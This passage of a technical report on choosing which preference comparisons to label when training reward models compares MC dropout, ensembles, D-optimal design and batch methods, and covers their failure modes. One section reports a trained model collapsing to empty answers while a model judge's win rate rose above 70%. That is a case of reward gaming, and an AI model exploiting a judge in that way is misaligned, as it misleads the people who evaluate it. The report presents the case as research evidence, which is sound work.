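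An additional experiment largely avoided this problem by using existing datasets, in which each prompt already had two answers and a label. The model was an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, trained on up to 100,000 samples from the Helpful-Harmless, Stanford and Jeopardy! data. The score used bounds on the reward instead of the Borda value. On the Helpful-Harmless and Stanford data, choosing prompts by this score did better late in training than random selection, further supervised training, or choosing prompts by the plain dropout variance of their answers' log-probabilities. GPT-3.5 judged the results, which were again noisy.

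This comparison is the closest the paper comes to an ablation, but it tests the selection rule rather than dropout, because the plain variance rule also uses dropout. Testing dropout would require running the same rule with a different uncertainty estimate, such as an ensemble. A simpler control would give every token the same standard deviation, to check whether dropout adds anything beyond answer length. Mehta and colleagues mention that epistemic neural networks, which vary their predictions by taking an extra random input, did about as well as dropout in their initial studies. They chose dropout because it needs less memory, and they give no figures for the comparison.

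They did check whether the dropout variance is related to the model's knowledge. On 20,560 quiz questions, the log-probabilities of incorrect answers varied most across dropout masks, and those of correct answers varied less when the model answered. They cautiously conclude that the variance is at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the log-probabilities of improbable tokens are more sensitive to changes in their raw scores (logits). If a mask changes only one token's logit, by a small amount, the token's log-probability changes by that amount times (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. The same change moves the log-probability of a token at 0.05 about 19 times as far as that of a token at 0.95. A model that already assigns lower probabilities to wrong answers would therefore show more variance on them, even if dropout added no information.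 Comparing correct and incorrect answers with similar probabilities would be a better test.

### Fewer human labels with a diversity term

The clearest saving with human labels comes from Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They used an ensemble instead of dropout, and tested it on human comparisons of Reddit and news summaries. They chose from pairs that people had already judged, so they could use the real answers and didn't need a simulated judge.

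Their method reached the same predictive performance as random selection with about 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news data. For example, if random selection needed 6,000 Reddit labels, the method would need about 4,000. At Gleave and Irving's five minutes per comparison, avoiding those 2,000 labels would save about 167 hours of human work.

Melo and colleagues blame earlier failures partly on poor uncertainty estimates and partly on batches full of redundant comparisons. They therefore add a term that rewards variety among the prompts. The score of a candidate is

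$$\text{information gain}+\beta\left[\log D(x)-\frac{\psi(n_x+1)}{d}\right]$$

The information gain comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The rest depends only on where the prompt lies in the *d*-dimensional space of the language model's features:

- *D*(*x*) is twice the distance from the prompt to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, so isolated prompts score higher.
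- $n_x$ is the number of nearby prompts that the method has already chosen.
- ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
- β sets how much variety counts relative to information gain.

Each time the method adds a prompt to the batch, it updates the counts, which lowers the scores of similar prompts. It updates the information gains only after people have labelled the full batch.

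The variety term doesn't use preference labels or disagreement between models, so the uncertainty estimate may not account for all of the saving over random selection. The method also beat other Bayesian rules that make batches more varied by adding randomness to the choice, which suggests that how the variety is produced matters too.

The formula could compute information gain just as easily from a small reward head's predictions under different dropout masks as from an ensemble. If most of the label saving comes from the variety term, replacing the ensemble with dropout might lose very little of it. Using dropout in this formula would at least be a fairer test of it than choosing batches by spread alone.

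### Counting what the labels have covered

Two other methods calculate the uncertainty in the reward model's last layer from the labelled comparisons, much as the Bayesian linear head does. The tests of both methods used a reward model in place of human judges.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, borrow from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the last-layer features of the two answers in pair *i*, and $p_i$ the predicted probability that the first one wins. The information in a set of comparisons is the Bayesian linear head's sum over labelled pairs, with the extra weight for close pairs restored:

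$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

They choose the batch with the largest determinant, which is called a D-optimal design. A large determinant means that the labels would narrow down the weights in many directions at once. Because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, a pair with even odds counts about 13 times as much as a pair where the model gives one response a 0.98 chance of being preferred, if the features differ by the same amount in both pairs.

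For example, suppose a model has two features and its matrix starts as the identity. Each label adds 1 to the diagonal entry for the feature on which the two answers being compared differ. Two labels on the same feature give a determinant of 3 × 1 = 3, while one label on each feature gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the D-optimal rule selects one label on each.

Searching through every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate the solution. They start from the matrix for the whole pool and calculate how strongly the determinant responds to each pair. Working out that derivative gives a score proportional to

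$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i^\top\mathcal I_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\Delta_i$$

This makes the calculation very fast but protects less against redundancy, because two identical pairs get the same score and the method could select both. A rare kind of comparison still scores higher than a common one, because the pool contains little information in its direction.

They tested eight methods on the Helpful and Harmless datasets with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. They then retrained a small network on the language model's features and measured how well it ranked 500 answers to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

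D-optimal selection performed best and varied least across five runs. The methods it beat included BatchBALD, which extends information gain to whole batches. Shen and colleagues plot learning curves but don't calculate the percentage of labels saved. Last-layer uncertainty was also enough in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks, so dropout's poor results probably come more from its failure to track what the labels have covered than from its use in the last layer.

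Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped D-optimal selection. Comparing answers to different prompts improved every method in most cases. These comparisons fix the constant added to the rewards, which can otherwise differ between prompts. A reward model can compare such answers by scoring both, but a person might find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a small reward model based on Pythia-70M. They draw a random set of plausible weights for this layer and take the answer that scores highest with those weights. They then choose a rival answer by mixing two criteria, one that favours strong rivals and one that favours the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

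With 1,400 labels, the best mixture reached 59.7% accuracy on test comparisons, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5% and random pairs 54.9%, but this was a single run. The random baseline did slightly worse with 2.5 times as many labels, which suggests the results vary a lot between runs.

Picking the best of five settings after seeing the test results also exaggerates the advantage, although all five beat random pairs in both experiments. In the larger experiment, choosing rivals purely by uncertainty gave 58.7% accuracy, while choosing them purely by strength gave 63.5%, the highest result. Uncertainty about the rival therefore seems to have contributed little there. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploring becomes less valuable once the reward model is accurate enough, but accuracy was only 54.9 to 63.5%,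 and one run isn't enough to tell whether they're right.

### Clear differences instead of uncertain ones

The largest saving comes from rules that favour pairs in which one answer is clearly better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* collects answers to each prompt from 30 language models, chooses two of them, and asks a large language model to score both. The answer with the higher average score is labelled as preferred. A head ensemble estimates the rewards and their uncertainty.

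The researchers used each set of chosen pairs both to fine-tune a language model by DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning scores are averages over four benchmarks, and reward model scores come from RewardBench 2.

| Selection rule | How it chooses two answers | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
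| InfoMax | Widest range of possible preference probabilities | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best answer under each of two random draws of the rewards | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | Best answer under one draw, worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Highest optimistic probability that one answer wins | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | One answer from a 32-billion-parameter model, one from a 0.6-billion one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

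InfoMax, the rule closest to choosing by spread, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For the reward model, it did better than random selection by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that the researchers count as a significant difference. DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection for both.

The two rules can choose different pairs. For example, the model might put the first answer's probability of winning between 0.95 and 0.99 for one pair, and between 0.10 and 0.90 for another. InfoMax chooses the second pair because its range is 0.80 wide instead of 0.04. DeltaUCB chooses the first pair because 0.99 is higher than 0.90, even though the model already gives the first answer at least a 0.95 probability of winning.

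This makes some sense for fine-tuning. A pair with one excellent and one poor answer gives the language model a useful example even if the label is predictable, while a pair of good answers gives it much less to learn from and has a noisier label.

The fine-tuned models needed only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB to beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which are closer to this report's question. They needed about 40,000 chosen pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

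These savings are only weak evidence for the uncertainty estimate. DeltaQwen had the highest fine-tuning score, even though it ignores uncertainty, assumes that the larger model's answer is better, and needs no labels. However, it was by far the worst for training reward models, and it also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. The main comparison also lacks the natural control, a rule that picks the largest predicted difference in reward and ignores the uncertainty.

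Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection in both columns. Its goal is to find the best answer, so it often compares two strong ones, and the resulting labels are less useful for training. Dwaracherla and colleagues used this approach in 2024 with an epistemic neural network, which Melo and colleagues describe as choosing among newly generated answers. The result in the table doesn't repeat that experiment.

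DeltaUCB's success with reward models is harder to reconcile with D-optimal design, which gives little weight to pairs with a clear favourite. The pool of answers may explain the difference. DeltaUCB's answers came from thirty language models of very different sizes, which produce some obviously poor answers, while Shen and colleagues chose among ten answers to each prompt from the same model. How many labels a rule saves may therefore depend as much on the candidate answers as on the uncertainty estimate.

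### When random selection holds its own

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a popular selection rule while training language models by DPO on the models' own newly generated answers. The rule first chooses the prompts where the model's answers have the highest entropy, then the answer pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters and used several reward models and language models as judges.

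The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point on harmlessness, as a percentage. Each cell gives the result for random selection, then the result for the selection rule, both averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
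| Skywork (strong reward model) | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |

The selection rule and random selection each did better in six of the twelve cells. The rule did better mostly with the two weaker judges, while random selection did better in five of the six cells with the stronger judges. With GPT-5-mini and Qwen, the rule was 19 points behind random selection, and the results barely varied between runs.

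The rule has large leads with the weaker judges partly because some runs with random selection collapsed. With DeBERTa as the judge, for example, Gemma lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on general benchmarks with random selection, but only 0.4 with the rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may help to stabilise training in such fragile cases, but say this never led to meaningful gains in win rate. Gemma did have a 21-point lead with the Beaver judge, but this could easily be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was about 20 points for both methods.

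In one of their examples, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing during training against Beaver. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the win rate from the model judge had risen above 70%. Such a win rate is therefore weak evidence unless someone also checks the answers or measures other abilities. The same caution applies to Mehta and colleagues' dropout results, although they used a stronger judge, and a different model supplied the training labels.

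This null result is weak evidence about MC dropout or ensembles, because the rule doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would be good answers, even if the model accurately predicts which ones people like. The entropy formula also sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so it favours prompts with long answers. The rule's second step, choosing the largest reward difference, did worse than D-optimal selection when Shen and colleagues tested it separately.

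Oh and colleagues argue that random selection does well because modern language models have learned so much in pretraining that almost any sample of their own answers is informative enough. *ActiveDPO* (2025) offers some support, reporting that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. It also predicts that the methods will perform alike when labels are very noisy, which would make it harder to save labels when people provide them than when a consistent model judge does.

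The computing time that selection adds is a weaker argument against it when people supply the labels. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the selection rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random selection. That is a large increase when a model supplies the labels almost for free. But Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare a single pair of summaries. If people supplied the labels, a rule that saved even one comparison per cycle would therefore save more human time than the 172 seconds of computing time it added.

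## How the choice of queries goes wrong

A selection rule saves human time only if the model learns more from the selected comparisons than from random ones. The rule can fail to achieve this in several ways, even when the uncertainty estimate does better than chance.

### Errors the model is sure about

Choosing queries by uncertainty can't find mistakes that the model is confident about. Suppose a reward model ranks 10,000 unlabelled pairs and gets 2,000 wrong. People label the 1,000 pairs with the largest spread and find 350 errors. A random 1,000 would contain about 200, so the spread is clearly informative. But 1,650 errors remain among the other 9,000 pairs, an error rate of 18.3%, compared with 20% at the start.

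If the hidden errors have the same causes as the ones people found, retraining on the new labels could fix both. Hidden errors with different causes can persist. For example, if every dropout mask overrates long answers, the pairs the model misranks as a result may have a small spread. People would rarely see those pairs, so retraining would leave the bias in place and the next round would skip them again.

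*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) provides some evidence on how much a good uncertainty estimate misses. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two answers directly, then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it judges. They used an estimate much like the Bayesian linear head, not dropout, and it grows as a pair gets further from the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons that tests whether a model prefers style to substance.

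| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty beat choosing them at random at every level. For every 100 uncertain pairs it received, the judge raised the number of correct rankings by about 32. However, it would also have added 11 for every 100 of the remaining pairs, which the model seemed surer about. These made up 55.9% of all pairs, so sending them too would have raised the share of correct rankings by another 6.2 percentage points.

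The obvious remedy is to label some random pairs as well. Random pairs can reveal any kind of mistake, but rare mistakes will rarely appear among them. In the example, people would find one error per 5.5 labels if they chose randomly from the remaining pairs, compared with one per 2.9 among the pairs with the largest spread. A random sample of 100 pairs would probably miss a mistake that affects one pair in 500.

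### Batches of near-duplicates

Retraining after every label takes too long with a large model, so most systems choose comparisons in batches. If they score each comparison separately, near-identical comparisons get nearly the same score and can fill a batch.

Suppose half the dropout masks give the first answer in a comparison a 0.9 chance of winning, and the other half give it 0.1. The information gain from labeling that comparison is 0.37 nats. If the masks split the same way on a second comparison, adding the two scores gives 0.74 nats, but the two labels together provide only 0.51 because the first already reveals a lot about the second. The second label adds 0.15 nats, so an unrelated comparison with an information gain of 0.2 would be a better choice.

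*BatchBALD* scores the whole batch together to avoid this double counting:

$$H(y_1,\dots,y_b)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{b}H(p_{k,i})$$

The first term is the joint entropy of all *b* labels, and $p_{k,i}$ is the prediction for comparison *i* under mask *k*. The method builds the batch one comparison at a time, adding the one that raises the joint score most. If the scores are exact, the batch's score is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best possible.

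To test the problem in an extreme form, the researchers made a version of the digit dataset MNIST with three slightly different copies of every image, and used MC dropout to choose ten images at a time. Scoring each image's information gain separately did worse than random selection, while scoring the images jointly still worked well. On the normal dataset, joint scoring needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for separate scoring. On a harder set of photos, with a pretrained network, joint scoring reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, compared with 1,330 for separate scoring.

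Joint scoring takes too much computation for large batches because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) propose a faster approximation in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*. The number grows more slowly for comparisons, which have two possible labels, than for digits, which have ten. Ten comparisons have only 1,024 possible combinations, while ten digits have 10 billion. But 32 comparisons have more than 4 billion, so even moderate batches require an approximation.

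The number of masks also limits a batch's joint score. Labels can at most identify which of the *K* masks is right, so the score can't exceed ln *K*. With 20 masks, the limit is 3.0 nats, which five well-chosen comparisons could reach. After that, the formula can barely rank further comparisons. Melo and colleagues avoid this limit by rewarding variety directly.

### Questions the model can't learn from

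Some comparisons look uncertain because they are hard to learn from, no matter how many labels people provide. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, studied this problem in models that answer questions about images. They tested eight selection methods, including predictive entropy and information gain with MC dropout, on five models and four datasets. Almost none of the methods beat random selection, and some did worse.

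To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25 to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. The researchers examined 100 of these questions from each of two datasets. In one dataset, all 100 required reading text in the image or using outside knowledge. In the other, each of the 100 either was ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects, or required several steps of reasoning.

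The selection methods picked many of these questions early and moved to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. Information gain is supposed to exclude randomness in the labels, but it picked these questions too, because the predictions for them differed between dropout masks.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly hard questions, the selection methods needed two to three times fewer labels than random selection. The benefit was smaller when they removed 25% and smaller still at 10%. This supports their explanation, but their filter could also remove easy questions that the model always got right, because it ranked questions by the average probability of the correct answer multiplied by how much that probability varied.

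This filter isn't practical, because it needs the correct answer to every question in the pool. One could instead let people skip comparisons they can't judge, then train a classifier to recognise and remove similar ones. But the classifier would also remove comparisons that a better-informed judge could answer, and those may be the ones whose labels would improve the reward model most.

In preference labelling, a hard case might be a pair of long proofs that the labeller can't check, or a pair of equally good jokes. People are likely to answer near-ties like the jokes inconsistently, and the uncertainty-based rules in *B-Pref* picked more of these near-ties.

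Asking several people about the same pair reduces the noise, but it helps least where the noise is worst. The majority of three people is right 90% of the time if each person picks the better answer 80% of the time, but only 65% of the time if each picks it 60% of the time. Either way, this takes three times as many labels.

### Too few labels to start with

The first rounds of selection rely on a model trained on very little data, so dropout may miss features that the labels don't cover, as in the example of answers in verse.

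The usual remedy is to start with random labels, but a small random sample can miss rare kinds of comparison. If one pair in 100 is about poetry, there is a 37% chance that 100 random pairs include none. With 300 pairs, the chance falls to 5%. Those 300 labels might be a large part of the budget, which would limit how many labels selection could save.

More initial labels don't guarantee success either. Karamcheti and colleagues varied the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool. On the largest dataset of human-written questions, active selection did relatively better when it started with 200,000 labelled examples instead of 40,000, but it still didn't beat random selection. Labelling the other 200,000 examples raised accuracy by only 2%, so there was also little left to gain by then.

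A poor first model doesn't always ruin the results. One *BatchBALD* experiment, on 47 kinds of letters and digits, began with no labels, so an untrained network chose the first five images. Joint scoring still beat random selection, but ordinary information gain didn't. Varied batches may therefore protect against a poor first model, at least when the network is small and the system can retrain after every five labels.

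### Chosen data misrepresent the pool

In the example at the start of this section, the reward model ranks 80% of the whole pool correctly but only 65% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest spread. Measuring accuracy on only those chosen pairs would underestimate its accuracy on the whole pool by 15 percentage points. Training on them also gives unusual pairs too much weight in the average loss.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct this by weighting each label. For a pool of *N* examples with *M* labels, the weight of the example chosen at step *m* is

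$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the procedure chose that example at that step. Under random selection, every weight is 1. With a pool of 10,000 and 1,000 labels, a first pick that was twice as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.55, and one that was half as likely gets 1.90.

The correction removes the bias only if every unlabelled example had some chance of being picked. Always taking the pair with the largest spread breaks this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, but if 10% of the choices are random, an early random pick gets a weight of about 9.1 and an early top-ranked pick about 0.1. By the end, the 100 or so random pairs account for about 95% of the total weight, so the estimate is hardly better than measuring accuracy on those pairs alone. Drawing pairs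 with probabilities that rise gradually with their uncertainty would use the labels better.

Removing the bias clearly helped linear regression, but it had little effect on neural networks, including one with MC dropout, or made them slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is too low. Choosing hard examples makes the loss too high, and the two biases partly cancel out.

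Their results suggest correcting the evaluation of a reward model but not necessarily its training. A small linear head on a frozen language model is more like linear regression and might benefit from correcting both, but they didn't test reward models. They also looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers they found that cited Gal and colleagues and used neural networks for active learning on images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

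### Queries far from what the policy does

A label can improve the reward model without improving the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that moves across a square towards a goal. The system searched all the agent's past behaviour and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Many of these clips showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on them could make the reward model more accurate overall but did little to improve the policy.

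Hu and colleagues instead used a single reward model and asked about clips chosen at random from the agent's most recent behaviour. They tested this on six simulated walking and running tasks and three robot arm tasks, with five runs each and error-free simulated labels. Their method learned faster from the same number of labels than two methods that chose clips by ensemble disagreement, and the advantage was substantial on all six walking and running tasks.

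The full method also trained the policy more often on recent behaviour and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones. In separate tests, asking about recent clips helped by itself, but the best results also required the extra policy training. The main experiments didn't test choosing the most uncertain of the recent clips, so they don't rule out that uncertainty helps when choosing among recent clips.

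This result complicates the advice to label a random share of the pool, because performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history. The random share should therefore come from the policy's current behaviour. Random recent samples would also help when the policy moves towards behaviour the reward model overrates, because they would include that behaviour even if every dropout mask scored it highly.

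With recent queries, the reward model may be accurate only near the current policy, so people have to keep labelling as the policy changes. In some of the harder tasks, the agent stopped improving after labelling stopped.

Training a language model on comparisons of its own new answers mostly avoids this mismatch. The mismatch remains when the pairs come from a fixed dataset of older models' answers, however well a selection rule ranks them.

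### Deciding when to ask

A system can decide during training whether each new pair needs a label, instead of ranking a pool. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, analyse a rule where the system requests a label only if the uncertainty is above a threshold. Their theoretical version measures uncertainty the same way as the Bayesian linear head. Each label reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so the number of requests is limited however long training continues.

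Dropout offers no such guarantee. In the example of answers that cite sources, the Bayesian head's uncertainty falls to 0.1 after 99 labels, so a threshold of 0.1 would stop further questions about that feature. The dropout spread was still 0.42 after 10,000 labels, so a threshold of 0.4 would never stop them. The threshold also has to be reset when the dropout rate changes, because the size of the spread changes even when the ranking doesn't.

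For language models, Ji and colleagues switch to a much simpler measure, the size of the reward difference implied by DPO. If it is below 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability between 0.18 and 0.82, the system asks for a label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. The paper's printed formula reverses these two cases.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 labelled pairs. The average covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

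| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Chosen labels only, threshold 0.8 | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |
| Chosen labels and own predictions, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
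| Chosen labels and own predictions, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |

The version with a threshold of 1.5 slightly beat ordinary DPO with about half the labels, but the gain doesn't seem to come from choosing which labels to request. When the model's own predictions weren't used as extra labels, training on 38,000 chosen labels did no better than ordinary DPO after 35,700. The differences in the averages are also small, and Ji and colleagues report no error bars.

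Training on the model's own predictions makes confident errors more dangerous, because the system then treats them as correct labels. In the earlier example, the system would add 9,000 of its own predictions as labels, and 1,650 of them would be wrong. This may partly explain why the lowest threshold reduced the mathematics score to well below the starting model's.

Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge is safer, because the system doesn't treat its own guesses on those pairs as correct. Xu and colleagues also used their method while training a language model. When they used uncertainty to choose 18.3% of the pairs for the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests. It won 28.5% when they chose a similar number at random, and 28.1% when they sent none. These gains are small, and the ranking of the methods varied on another benchmark.

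The uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of the pairs took 540 seconds when Xu and colleagues chose them by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they chose at random. If people also need more time for uncertain pairs, counting labels will overstate how much work a selection rule saves.

Xu and colleagues used their judge's answers to train the language model directly and didn't retrain the reward model on them. Their experiment therefore tests whether uncertainty identifies mistakes, but not whether the reward model learns more from labels on uncertain pairs. They suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding the answers to the reward model's training data, which would test that too.

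### Which failures come from dropout

Some of these failures would remain even if dropout were replaced with exact Bayesian uncertainty. Any rule that is more likely to pick some pairs than others makes the labelled data unrepresentative. A rule that scores pairs separately can fill a batch with near-duplicates, and one that doesn't take the policy into account can select pairs that show behaviour that no longer matters.

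Confident errors, unlearnable questions and poor early choices also affect ensembles, but dropout probably makes these problems worse. Choosing queries by dropout uncertainty can miss untested features or whole classes, and it can favour pairs with a clear winner, where people's answers are predictable.

The problem most specific to dropout is that the spread of its predictions doesn't have to fall after people answer. Dropout may therefore keep choosing a group of unlearnable questions that a Bayesian head would eventually stop choosing.

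### Checks to run first

Two quick tests can catch programming mistakes before anyone pays for labels. Comparing an answer with itself should give a spread of exactly zero, because the model should score both copies with the same dropout masks. Comparing different answers should usually give a spread above zero. If it never does, dropout is probably switched off.

The next step is to label a random share of the pairs, drawn from the current policy's behaviour, and keep some only for testing. With 200 test pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 2 or 3 points would need more like 1,000 pairs. The rest can be used to train a baseline model, to check whether training on the chosen pairs works better than training on the same number of random ones.

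If two people independently label a sample of chosen pairs and a sample of random pairs, their agreement rates can show whether the rule prefers questions that people can't answer consistently. If each person picks a particular answer with probability 0.9, the two will agree 82% of the time. If that probability is 0.6, they will agree only 52% of the time. Agreement near 50% on the chosen pairs would mean that many of the labels the rule requests are close to random.

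The held-out labels can also show whether the reward model makes more errors when the spread is larger. The size of the rank correlation matters more than its p-value, because a modest correlation can give a tiny p-value when there are many pairs. Xu and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³⁶ for the link between uncertainty and accuracy on RM-Bench, but with 11,943 pairs, a correlation of about −0.22 would be enough to produce it.

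Part of any correlation between the spread and errors may come from the predicted probability alone, since models make more mistakes on pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5. To test whether the spread adds information, one can take pairs with a predicted probability between, say, 0.80 and 0.85, split them into halves with larger and smaller spread, and compare the error rates. If the rates are the same, one ordinary prediction would be just as useful as running all the dropout masks.

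Finally, dropout should be compared with an ensemble that uses the same total computation for training and scoring. For a large language model, the ensemble could be a set of small heads on a frozen network, which by the earlier estimate takes less computation than fine-tuning the whole model with dropout before its output. Each method should choose the same number of comparisons from the same pool, and the same kind of reward model should then be trained on each set.
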